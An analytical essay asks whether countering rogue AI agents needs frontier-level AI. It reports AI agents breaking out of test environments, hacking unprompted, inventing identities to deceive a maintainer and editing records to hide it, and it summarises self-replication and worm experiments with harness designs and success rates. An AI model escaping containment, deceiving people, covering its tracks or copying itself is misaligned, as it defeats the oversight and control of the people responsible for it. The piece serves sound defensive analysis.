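# Does countering rogue AI agents require frontier-level AI?

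## Rogue agents, frontier models and the three claims in dispute

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, against the intent of its developer or operator and outside their control. Real cases began to appear in the news in 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, it emerged that an Australian man's request for his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class had led to the country's first known autonomous AI hack, as Axios reported in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

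Neither case is reported to have led to an outbreak, meaning a population of rogue agents that keeps itself running on machines its makers do not control. An outbreak is still hypothetical. If one happened, would defenders need AI as capable as the agents, or more capable, to stop it? The answer matters beyond computer security, because anyone who thinks only stronger AI can contain rogue AI has a reason to build stronger AI sooner.

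### Agents, weights and the off switch

An AI agent combines a model, usually a large language model, with ordinary software that developers call a harness or framework. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness gives the model a task, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (such as running a command or opening a web page) and feeds the results back to the model. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* describes agents in these deflating terms, as programs that prompt a model again and again.

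The harness is easy to get. In August 2026 the security firm Dream found evidence of an attack on a government in which up to eight agents, working in parallel over four days, compromised 85 accounts and reached more than 2,500 personnel records. Furze's *Rogue AI* says the whole setup came from two agent frameworks that anyone can download.

The model is the scarcer part. It is a set of files holding its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what it produces for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Companies usually sell access to their frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time, released or not) without handing over the weights. The customer's software sends text to the company's servers and gets text back. An agent that depends on such a service stops working once the company refuses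 its requests. No company has that power over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, or over a copy run from stolen weights.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said in a discussion that AIhub (2026) ran in November that an agent that has to call a company's model gives defenders "a point of control". But he added that agents have no cryptographic identity of their own. They carry API keys, strings of characters that identify the account making a request, and a company can learn little from a key about who or what is using it. The LessWrong thread *but have the weights left the server* (July 2026) suggests that an agent whose weights never left the company might still keep running by maintaining a supply of stolen credentials, or by paying for access with stolen money once the model is on public sale. Although this is speculation about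 a future agent, it shows a real limit of the off switch, which works only on accounts that someone has already recognised as rogue.

An agent might also run on the developer's own hardware without the developer's knowledge. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (June 2024) distinguishes this hidden run from one in which stolen weights run on hardware the developer does not control. The developer can still shut down the hidden run if it finds the machines involved. Goedecke's *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* describes a more unusual route, in which an agent could publish its own weights and people who found the model useful would choose to keep it running.

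### Four kinds of rogue activity

Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) divides such activity into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. When he wrote it in October 2026, the first two had happened and the last two had not.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or trickery. Human criminals do it daily. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from such attacks at trillions of dollars a year but calls the problem largely manageable, because much of the defence is finding flaws as early as attackers do and patching them.

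Breaking out means crossing the boundary of the environment in which a developer has confined an agent. The press often confused this with breaking in. In early August, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* pointed out that of the incidents then public, only the Hugging Face attack involved an AI breaking out. In the cases that Anthropic disclosed, as Furze notes, the models' instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access, so the models crossed no boundary by using it. A month later, Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), counted three major incidents of agents evading containment. One had only just come to light, but another was a case that Transformer had left out. Whether an agent broke out matters for judging its capability, because using access that was left open takes much less skill than defeating a security control.

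An outbreak could begin with a full escape, in which an agent gets itself running beyond its developer's reach and stays there. It could also begin without an escape, if an agent built on an open-weight model started to copy itself, since those weights are already widely available. Either way, the population of rogue agents would depend on self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Researchers have tested this ability in laboratories.

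Insider infiltration depends on trust. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (May 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and extends the idea to AI systems that take over human tasks. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* applies the idea to government agencies, where models may have authorised access to classified information and restricted networks. An agent with such access does not need to break in. A security team that gives a frontier model free access to its networks to hunt rogue agents also creates a potential insider.

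"Had not happened" here means that nobody has reported a case. *…but have the weights left the server?* objects that the July incident was treated as closed although nobody had demanded evidence that no rogue copy was still running. Ritika Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more generally that the ability to detect loss of control has lagged behind AI capabilities. Neither gives a reason to think an agent has escaped, but both give a reason not to treat the lack of reports as proof that none has.

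Several experts dislike the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent in the July attack had "not gone rogue" but had cheated to complete its task. An expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* likewise warned against treating capability as evidence of intent. In the AIhub discussion, Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen compared the companies to someone who brings an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and then blames the dog.

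This objection seems right about blame, but it matters less for defence, because the definition above concerns control, not malice, and a server is just as compromised when the intruder was only trying to pass a test. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, treats AIs that hack systems on their own, "not even maliciously", as potentially the most destabilising kind of AI hacking. The objection is stronger on persistence, because an agent that breaks in to finish a task may well stop when it is done, whereas an outbreak requires agents that carry on. The incidents of 2026 are therefore better evidence of what agents can do to a target than of any tendency to persist.

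### What an escaped agent would need

Nate Soares, an AI safety advocate, sees the incidents as a sign that agents will take resources that serve their purposes. In July the resource was internet access. He told The Star, in *When AI goes rogue* (2026), that the next might be energy, computing power or people the agents recruit as helpers, though he added, "We're not there yet". Defenders, in turn, can try to take away whatever resources an agent needs to last.

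| What the agent needs | How it might get it | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rent servers, hijack other people's machines, or call a company's model | Cut off hosting and model access |
| Money or stolen access | Earn, steal or defraud; reuse passwords and API keys | Freeze accounts, cancel keys |
| Ways onto new machines | Exploit software flaws, trick people | Fix the flaws, warn the people |
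| Concealment | Use false identities, alter records, lie dormant | Find the agents and investigate them |

Some of these needs depend on chokepoints, services that many agents use and few firms run, such as cloud computing and payments. A defender who can get those firms to act may not have to outwit the agents. The need for concealment is harder to attack that way, and the 2026 incidents include small examples of concealment. Techdirt reports that OpenAI agents that had taken over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board created an account with the same name as the administrator's, except for one Cyrillic letter in place of the similar-looking Latin one.

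In two further tasks, defenders act on the agents directly. They can remove copies, either one at a time or in a takedown, a coordinated operation that disables malicious software across many machines by seizing or redirecting what it depends on. The important measure for this task is the removal rate, which is the rate, per copy per day, at which defenders find and shut down running copies. Defenders can also send other AI systems to attack the agents.

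How much of this is enough depends on what "stopping" an outbreak means. Dietterich believes that some old computer viruses still circulate on hardware that nobody has retired, but that new computers are immune to them. Defenders made those viruses unimportant without eradicating them. Removing every copy of an agent from the internet would be far harder than keeping its numbers and reach small, and might require far more capable tools.

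### Three claims about the defence

Someone who says that it takes powerful AI to stop powerful AI could mean quite different things.

The **parity claim** is that defenders need AI at least as capable as the rogue agents. Suppose the agents run on a stolen copy of this year's model and a bank protects itself with last year's. If the claim is right, the bank's defence is inadequate however well its staff use the older model.

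The **frontier-access claim** is that defenders need the best AI that already exists. Suppose the agents run on an open-weight model, while one company holds a much stronger model that it has not released. If the claim is right, a national cybersecurity agency needs access to the unreleased model, because the best one on public sale is not enough. The best existing model is not always on sale. OpenAI attributed the July attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

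The **acceleration claim** is that defenders need stronger AI than now exists, and so must build it sooner than planned. For example, an outbreak of rogue agents would give a company that plans to start training its next model in a year a reason to start now.

Let *r* be the capability of the rogue agents' model, *f* that of the best model in existence, and *T* the least capability with which the defence can succeed. The parity claim is then *T* ≥ *r*, the frontier-access claim is *T* = *f*, and the acceleration claim has the premise *T* > *f*. Because the agents' model is itself one of the models in existence, *r* cannot exceed *f*. So if *T* equals *f*, the first two claims are true and the third is false. In the cybersecurity agency's case, this means the defence works if the agency borrows the unreleased model, and nobody has to train a new one. The obstacle is access, which depends on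 contracts, price and trust.

An argument for acceleration therefore needs a premise beyond parity. One possible premise is that the agents will improve themselves, or train successors, faster than the companies can advance the frontier. Another is that defenders need a margin over the attackers that existing models do not provide, which is most plausible when the escaped model is itself the best in existence, so that *r* equals *f*. Even then, *T* > *f* would show only that stronger AI would help. Whether to build it faster is a separate question, and doing so would have its own costs.

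The notation oversimplifies by treating capability as a single number. A model may be very good at finding software flaws and poor at planning over months. *T* also differs from task to task. Cancelling a known API key requires no AI, while finding a flaw that no human has noticed may require a very capable model.

### Speed, scale and skill

A stronger model might improve a defender's speed, scale or skill, which are easy to lump together. Speed is how soon the defender acts after something happens. Scale is how many machines, accounts or messages it can watch at once. Skill is how hard a task it can do, such as recognising a deception that a weaker system would miss every time.

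Only skill depends closely on the model's capability. A defender can often get speed from automatic rules that act without waiting for a person, and scale from running many copies of a cheap model. The Dream case shows that the same is true for attackers, since running eight agents in parallel takes only modest engineering. When a defender fails because its staff read too slowly or too little, a frontier model may be one of several remedies. If the defender saw the evidence but did not understand it, more copies of the same weak model may not help.

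One incident shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. During a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, according to the institute's report, which Techdirt quotes. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This deception took skill, and detecting it from the text alone might have too. But the agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, first triggered the institute's security alert. A simple rule can flag Tor traffic, so the skill needed to catch the agent did not depend on its skill at deceiving people. This is a single case, in an organisation that was running the test and monitoring its own network, and it doesn't show how hard it would be to catch agents that avoided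 such obvious signals.

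## The argument that only more capable AI can stop rogue AI

People who believe that only powerful AI can stop rogue AI seldom spell out their reasoning, but the various versions fit together into one argument:

1. Rogue agents act at machine speed, so people cannot respond in time.
2. The agents adapt to what defenders do, so fixed defences fail.
3. Anticipating an adaptive opponent takes at least as much skill as the opponent has.
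4. The agents become more capable over time.
5. Defenders therefore need AI at least as capable as the agents, and must keep it ahead of them.

The speed premise has official backing in Britain. In July 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a planned national defence system called Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the centre wants the system because attackers will soon be able to automate an entire intrusion and overwhelm human defenders. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC wants AI agents to find weaknesses and defend against them, with or without a person involved.

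In September, *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reported an unnamed AI executive's analogy for the premises about adaptation and anticipation. Parents who want to keep a teenager in at night may forbid leaving by the doors, the garage or the windows, but few would think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. The executives conclude that if people cannot imagine every move a capable agent might make, AI will have to help them do it.

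The idea that defenders must keep ahead is also common in ordinary cybersecurity. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, is about using advanced AI "to stay ahead of attackers". By December, O'Malley (2026) had adapted a slogan for the argument from the American gun debate, in *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy*.

### Clark, Bengio and LeCun

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in *Import AI 467*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter, that people may need to release their own agents onto the internet as "white blood cells". He was responding to a laboratory experiment in which researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, around an open-weight model. The model ran on the graphics chips of compromised machines and worked out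 a separate attack for each new target. It detected vulnerabilities about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those, and then copied itself in 88% of cases, so about 37% of full attacks succeeded. If one copy failed, another could try a different approach, and there was no central server for defenders to shut down.

The model dated from 2025 and fitted on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it was far from the frontier when Clark wrote. The researchers had also given it a lot of help, including ready-made tools for copying itself. The worm was worrying because it was persistent and decentralised, and neither quality required great intelligence. White blood cells protect a body because they are numerous and can reach almost every part of it, so the comparison with them does not suggest that defenders need great intelligence either. Clark's suggestion is a reason to want many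 automated defenders, but he did not specify how capable they would have to be.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, called for research on safe, defensive AI as a "Plan B" in case regulation failed to prevent rogue AI. He thought it logical to use help that is smarter than humans against an enemy that is also smarter than humans, and he wanted the defensive systems to surpass the rogue ones.

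His plan for achieving this depended on secrecy. Bengio expected the makers of a rogue AI to rely on the latest published research, so a group of laboratories that kept its advances confidential would have a lead. The laboratories would be independent non-profits in several democracies, funded largely by governments, and would share their progress with one another. If one of them accidentally produced a rogue AI, it would face several good AIs "of at least equal capability". In that case Bengio was relying on parity rather than a lead, since the rogue AI would have come from the same secret programme.

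Bengio's other writings put less weight on superior capability. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he agreed that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help against a rogue one, but he did not consider this a "silver bullet". He worried most that a new algorithm could suddenly put one system far above all the others. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he doubted that a majority of good AIs would be sure to defeat a rogue minority, because the rogue AIs could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker, such as a biological weapon developed in secret and released all at once.

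Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has been much more confident. In a 2019 exchange recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he claimed that a machine designed only to neutralise an evil superintelligent machine would "win every time" if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He added that a superintelligent machine's size and needs would make it vulnerable to physical attack. Such an attack takes little intelligence, he argued, noting that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent.

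If LeCun is right, defenders don't need to be more capable than the agent in general, and perhaps don't need general intelligence. RAND's proposals for programs that hunt rogue agents rest on a similar hope. But LeCun's generalisation is too strong. A chess program beats every grandmaster because neither side can change the rules of chess. As Bengio's point about choosing the form of attack suggests, an agent that is losing to a specialist in one kind of contest may be able to start another kind. Specialised defenders should do best when they target something the agent can't avoid doing, such as running each copy of itself on a chip somewhere.

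LeCun made a different case on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He predicted a contest of "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". An AI that tried to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat the message as spam. This version does assume parity, but LeCun expected parity to arrive without special effort, because AI would progress gradually and breakthroughs would spread quickly between companies. His optimism therefore depends on AI not making the kind of sudden jump that Bengio fears.

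### Speed calls for automation

Simple automatic rules can act fast, as when a bank's software blocks a card within a second of a suspicious payment. Intelligence still matters indirectly, because it affects how often an automatic system is wrong. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of them rogue agents, and a rule that cuts off 99% of the agents and 0.1% of the other customers. The rule would stop 99 agents but also cut off about 1,000 legitimate customers. The company could accept that if those customers only had to prove their identity, but not if it meant switching off a hospital's servers. A model that made fewer mistakes would let the company take drastic action quickly in more cases. How good the model must be depends on how closely the agents resemble ordinary customers, which is a narrower matter than their overall capability.

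Much of the delay in real organisations has little to do with analysis. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) summarises an NCSC blog post built on security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that offensive problems are technical while "all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker can get a clear answer about whether a flaw works by trying it, while a defender has to get a budget approved to replace an old server, or persuade someone to accept an interruption while engineers install a patch. AI is good at problems with clear answers, so it helps attackers more readily than defenders.

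This asymmetry is a weak argument for powerful defensive AI, because a stronger model cannot approve the budget or take the blame when a factory stops working. An organisation will gain more speed by deciding in advance who may disconnect which machines than by buying a better model and leaving that decision to a committee. Bomey and Sabin note that some security teams are already overwhelmed by the choice of what to buy.

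### What adaptation can and cannot defeat

Adaptation works well against a defence that relies on recognising attacks. If a filter blocks a list of known malicious programs, an agent can write a new one. In the 2019 debate, Bengio mentioned a related result about generative adversarial networks, in which one model learns to produce fakes and another, the discriminator, learns to spot them. If the discriminator stops learning, the first model tends to settle on a single output that fools it. Bengio was discussing how to train AI systems to behave well, but the lesson also applies to a detector that agents can test repeatedly and that its owners never update.

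Other defences work without recognising an attack. However well an agent reasons or words its requests, it cannot run on a server that has no electricity or use an API key that has been revoked. In the executive's story, the parents could have kept the teenager in by controlling the supply of diesel, without anticipating the bulldozer.

Danny Jenkins, the chief executive of the security firm ThreatLocker, recommends controls that work in roughly this way. He told Alspach (2026), in *ThreatLocker CEO*, that the idea of fighting AI with AI is "complete garbage", and that companies should instead use deny-by-default policies, which block everything not expressly allowed. Jenkins has a commercial interest because his company sells such controls, and he accepts that AI can investigate unusual activity much faster than people can. But his argument against relying on AI is sound, though limited.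 To list the actions it permits, a company only has to know its own business, without predicting what an attacker will try, as it would have to do to list forbidden actions.

An agent can respond to such controls by stealing an identity on the permitted list, finding a flaw in the software that enforces the list, or looking for a substitute for what it has lost. The Toronto worm had no API key to lose, but it still needed the chips in the machines it had taken over, and the owner of each machine had the right to unplug it. Withdrawing a resource therefore works against an adaptive agent only to the extent that defenders can also close off the alternatives, and how hard that is depends more on how many alternatives exist than on how capable the defenders' AI is.

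### Hiding, seeking and keeping up

The premise about anticipation, which links the agents' capability to the defenders', is the weakest. Hiding from a search and carrying one out are different tasks, and which is harder varies. The premise would fit a contest like chess, in which both sides do the same thing and the better player usually wins. Customs officers with a trained dog can find drugs without being better at smuggling than the smugglers. LeCun compared defensive AI to the police, and police forces do not require each detective to be cleverer than the cleverest criminal.

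The difference does not always favour the seeker. The campaign group PauseAI judges in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that AI-written text is beating the tools meant to detect it, and points out that OpenAI withdrew its own detector. OpenAI was as well placed as anyone to build one, but having models as capable as those that wrote the text did not help enough. So the premise can fail in either direction, because the defender may need much less capability than the agents for some tasks and much more for others.

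Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a reason to think that a somewhat weaker AI may be enough to defend against an extremely strong one. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI kills humanity with biological weapons. Buterin reasoned that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then. He objected to imagining an attacker with future technology and a defender with only today's. The argument works when the defensive job is simpler than the offensive one and the defender has time to finish it before the attack.

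The remaining premise is that rogue agents improve. They might switch to newer open-weight models, steal better ones or train themselves. Suppose defenders need to be more capable than the agents by some margin *m*. In the earlier notation, the least capability that works is then *T* = *r* + *m*, and the best existing model is capable enough as long as *m* is no larger than *f* − *r*, the gap between the frontier and the agents' model. If the agents run on an open-weight model a year behind the frontier, defenders with access to the best models may already have the margin they need. As both sides improve, the defenders have to keep replacing their models, but nobody has to build new ones faster than planned.

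That margin disappears when *r* equals *f*. Agents could also erase it by improving faster than the companies do, but this would be difficult with stolen computing power because the companies train with far more. Bengio similarly argued that rogue organisations would probably have less money and fewer top scientists than an international project. But he also feared a sudden algorithmic advance, which could quickly raise *r* above everything else. In that case, *T* might well exceed any capability that defenders had.

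### The general advantages of each side

Even where skill matters, the two sides start with different advantages. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines whether AI under human control could stop AI capable of taking over the world, and identifies the law as a basic difference between them. A defensive AI must act legally because its owner is liable for what it does, while a rogue AI can break into servers, deceive people and hire helpers with stolen money. But the defender may have legal access to money, staff, public credibility and the help of the authorities.

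| | Rogue agents | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Can steal, hack and bribe | Must obey the law, but can call on police and courts |
| Access | Must break into, rent or borrow every machine | Own the machines, accounts and networks |
| Initiative | Choose the target, the method and the moment | Can prepare the ground in advance |
| Priorities | Can devote all their effort to the attack | Treat security as one cost among many |
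| Cooperation | Must coordinate without giving themselves away | Can share warnings and evidence openly |

The law may limit how Clark's white blood cells could be used. According to the forum post, perhaps only an official police AI could lawfully intervene on a machine without the owner's permission. A private company that released agents to clean up other people's computers might be committing the same offence as the intruder. Governments could relax the rules for defensive AI, but that would create its own dangers.

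Security specialists often say that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to close them all. This is true of breaking in, but an outbreak of rogue agents partly reverses the roles. The agents have to protect their own machines, accounts and money every day, while the people hunting them need only one good clue to find a copy. This gives an advantage to defenders who want to keep the population small, but those who want to eradicate it have to find every copy, since a single survivor may be enough to start again.

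*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also warns that a defender with more of these advantages can still lose, if the attacker can win in one area and victory there is enough for a takeover. The post estimates that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity, though it calls these estimates speculative. The warning applies more to catastrophic attacks than to outbreaks, because a rogue population that is merely surviving has not won anything decisive. But a defence that limits the agents' numbers could still fail if a few of them can do enormous damage.

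### When agents can turn people against the defence

Most of the defenders' advantages depend on people. A cloud company owns its servers, but an employee has to decide to switch one off, and a court may have to approve seizing one. A sufficiently capable agent could influence these decisions without tampering with the servers. It could convince a hosting firm that it is a legitimate customer, or hire a lawyer who sincerely believes the police have made a mistake.

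In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio gave two reasons why this might work. Criminal organisations would probably carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that an AI was paying them, and people who had come to depend on an AI's services might resist attempts to unplug it. The forum post adds that some owners may want their AI to take power, and that if an AI could take over without breaking any law, nobody would have the right to stop it.

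Agents might not even have to cause the resistance. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists people's lack of trust in good AI among the reasons it could fail to stop bad AI, along with limited resources and the attacker's advantages. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* explores a scenario in which people have already switched off the other AIs that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. Switching off AIs could be a popular policy after a serious outbreak.

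All this is speculation about future agents, but it shows when the argument for parity would be sound. Bribery and fraud alone are not enough to make it so. Human criminals have corrupted police forces and courts, and governments have fought back with outside investigators and rules that require two signatures, without having to be smarter than every criminal. Such safeguards work because an honest official can usually tell, at least on reflection, when something is wrong. They would stop working if agents became better than experienced people at persuasion and long-term strategy, so that the officials who control the servers, bank accounts and warrants could no longer tell whose interests they were serving. Those officials would need advice from AI, and an AI much weaker than the agents might be deceived too.

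The threshold is therefore above human level in persuasion and strategy, and agents could be superb hackers without reaching it. They would also need to replace lost machines and money at least as fast as defenders took them away. Otherwise, a defence set up before the persuasion began could still wear them down. None of the incidents made public in 2026 involved agents that could do either for long.

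Beyond the threshold, a defender must be at least as capable as the rogue AI, but even that may not be enough. In Bengio's scenario, a surprise attack with a biological weapon could succeed against a defender of equal or greater intelligence. The defender would also need supervision. When LeCun's ally Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, proposed "protector robots" in the 2019 debate, the AI researcher Stuart Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying". Bengio took him to mean that the protectors could have misaligned goals too, and would be armed. An AI able to see through agents that can manipulate judges and executives could probably manipulate its own supervisors, and Bengio concedes in his 2023 essay that nobody yet knows how to build an AI guaranteed to be safe.

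## How capable an agent can be while staying hidden

Whether existing AI gives defenders enough of a margin depends on *f* − *r*, the gap between the frontier and the rogue agents' model. Rogue agents cannot raise *r* freely, because larger models need more hardware, and the hardware that runs the largest models is scarce, expensive and closely watched. An agent that has to stay hidden must therefore run on a smaller model, which will make more mistakes.

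### Why large models are hard to hide

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into memory. Each weight takes half a byte to two bytes, depending on how coarsely the operator rounds it, so a model with 27 billion weights (usually called parameters) needs roughly 14 to 54 gigabytes. Frontier models are far bigger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, mentions estimates that some have upwards of 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, those weights would fill more than 60 of the 80-gigabyte graphics processing units (GPUs) that data centres use for AI, and would take about 11 hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Nolan points out that a developer can monitor and shut down a model that has to run in a data centre.

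A small model can run almost anywhere, but it may not be much use. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The file took up 768 megabytes, and the model wrote about 13 tokens (word fragments) a second while the board continued its normal job. The model followed three simple style rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33% brightness. But when Saxton asked for the garage light, which was not one of the three devices the model was allowed to control, the model produced a command to switch it on instead of refusing. A version with four times as many parameters might have done better, but it would not fit in the board's spare memory.

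This was one evening's test with six prompts, and nobody would expect such a small model to break into a server. But the test shows the kind of error that matters for an agent working alone. A break-in followed by an installation takes many steps, and errors accumulate. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish the job 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time.

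### Palisade's test of copying between servers

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published an experiment covering the whole process, from breaking into a server to starting a working copy there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a single prompt to break into a named server, obtain the login details and install a model there together with its harness. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

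The open-weight models in the test, all from the Qwen family, copied themselves. The researchers did not have the weights of the Claude and GPT models, so those agents installed the largest Qwen model instead. The percentages below leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Hardware it ran on | Took full control of the server | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Company's servers | 100% | 6% |
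| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Company's servers | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Company's servers | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two 80 GB GPUs | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | One 80 GB GPU | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One 80 GB GPU | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One 80 GB GPU | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models improved as well, from 0% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 33% with GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

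The rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year and came from the models getting better at installing the weights, rather than at hacking. Claude Opus 4 already took control of the server in every run, but it usually failed afterwards, when it had to move about 119 gigabytes of weights and get them running on an unfamiliar machine. The test is a poor measure of which Claude model hacks best, because the servers were so easy to break into that none of them failed.

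Each server had one simple flaw, planted by the researchers, and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a real company might have. The login details were stored in places where real web applications seldom keep them. The agents also knew which server to attack, and that server had suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck in the real world would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, which they did not test.

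In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It exploited a different flaw at each stop, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. The researchers tested only this one chain and ended it after three hops. In repeated laboratory trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

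The Guardian's *‘No one has done this in the wild’* (2026) reported security experts' view that the tests were simplified and that defenders could detect the network traffic. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about rogue AI, though one of them, Casanova-Mazet, said that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory".

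The objection about traffic is right in principle. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning among the signs that an agent is copying itself, but somebody has to be looking for them. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the researchers cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that put the median time for a company to detect an intrusion at 10 days. Some agents also chose, without any suggestion from the researchers, to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, which would look routine at a company that works with AI.

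A 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out more in an ordinary office, but such an office is less likely to own the GPUs the agent needs. Most machines that can run a fairly capable model belong to people who bought them for heavy computing and may notice when their own work slows down. This makes staying hidden for long harder than the first break-in, and Palisade's runs were too short to test whether an agent could do it.

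### What a small model can do with a good harness

The Toronto worm that prompted Clark's remark about white blood cells ran for much longer. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes 15 separate week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each run began with one agent on one machine. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network.

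Like other models that fit on a single GPU, the worm's model tended to forget passwords it had found, retry attacks that had already failed and write code with syntax errors. To compensate, Guan and colleagues built a harness that divided an attack into phases and gave the model only the information relevant to each phase. After the opening steps against a target, a separate call to the model checked each new plan against what had already failed. Ready-made tools handled the most error-prone work.

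Even with this help, most attacks failed. When the worm found the right flaw but failed to exploit it, the attack code was faulty about two-thirds of the time. The worm made up for these failures by trying repeatedly, which took time. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network.

The worm also made no attempt to hide. The researchers left out concealment features to avoid building something useful to criminals, and the worm left consistent traces that monitoring software could have picked up, but no such software was running. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine. The 61.8% figure therefore measures how far a conspicuous agent can spread when nobody tries to stop it.

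Guan and colleagues warn that a future worm could apply the same reasoning to evasion, for example by cleaning up logs or imitating normal traffic. That is plausible, but evasion would add steps to every attack, and a model that often gets the syntax of its attack code wrong will presumably make mistakes in hiding its activity too. A stealthy worm would also have to limit how often it retried, and this worm relied on retries to recover from its errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model of this size can be both persistent and stealthy.

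### From GPUs to television boxes

An agent could try to do without GPUs if defenders would look for it there. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an October 2026 paper by two Anthropic researchers (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), examines this possibility for cheap household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes. A population of agents running on such devices would have no central point that anyone could switch off.

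One of their demonstrations tested only whether the hardware could run a useful model. The researchers connected 15 television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory and costing about $55, and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them. The model worked, but as Saxton notes, it produced only 0.39 tokens a second. If an attack takes 300 calls to the model, in line with the hundreds that the Toronto worm needed, and each call produces 500 tokens, the 15 boxes would need more than four days to write the text for attacking one target.

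In a separate test of spreading, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, placed a worm on one of them and tasked it with finding the others, copying itself across and getting a model running on each. According to Nolan, GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

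The television boxes thus ran a model that was too weak to spread by itself, and the model that could spread was too big to run on them. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, thought even the more modest claims went too far. He objected that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote, "The experiment was engineered to succeed". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted that the tests left out some security steps, and Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound because they had left a debugging port open.

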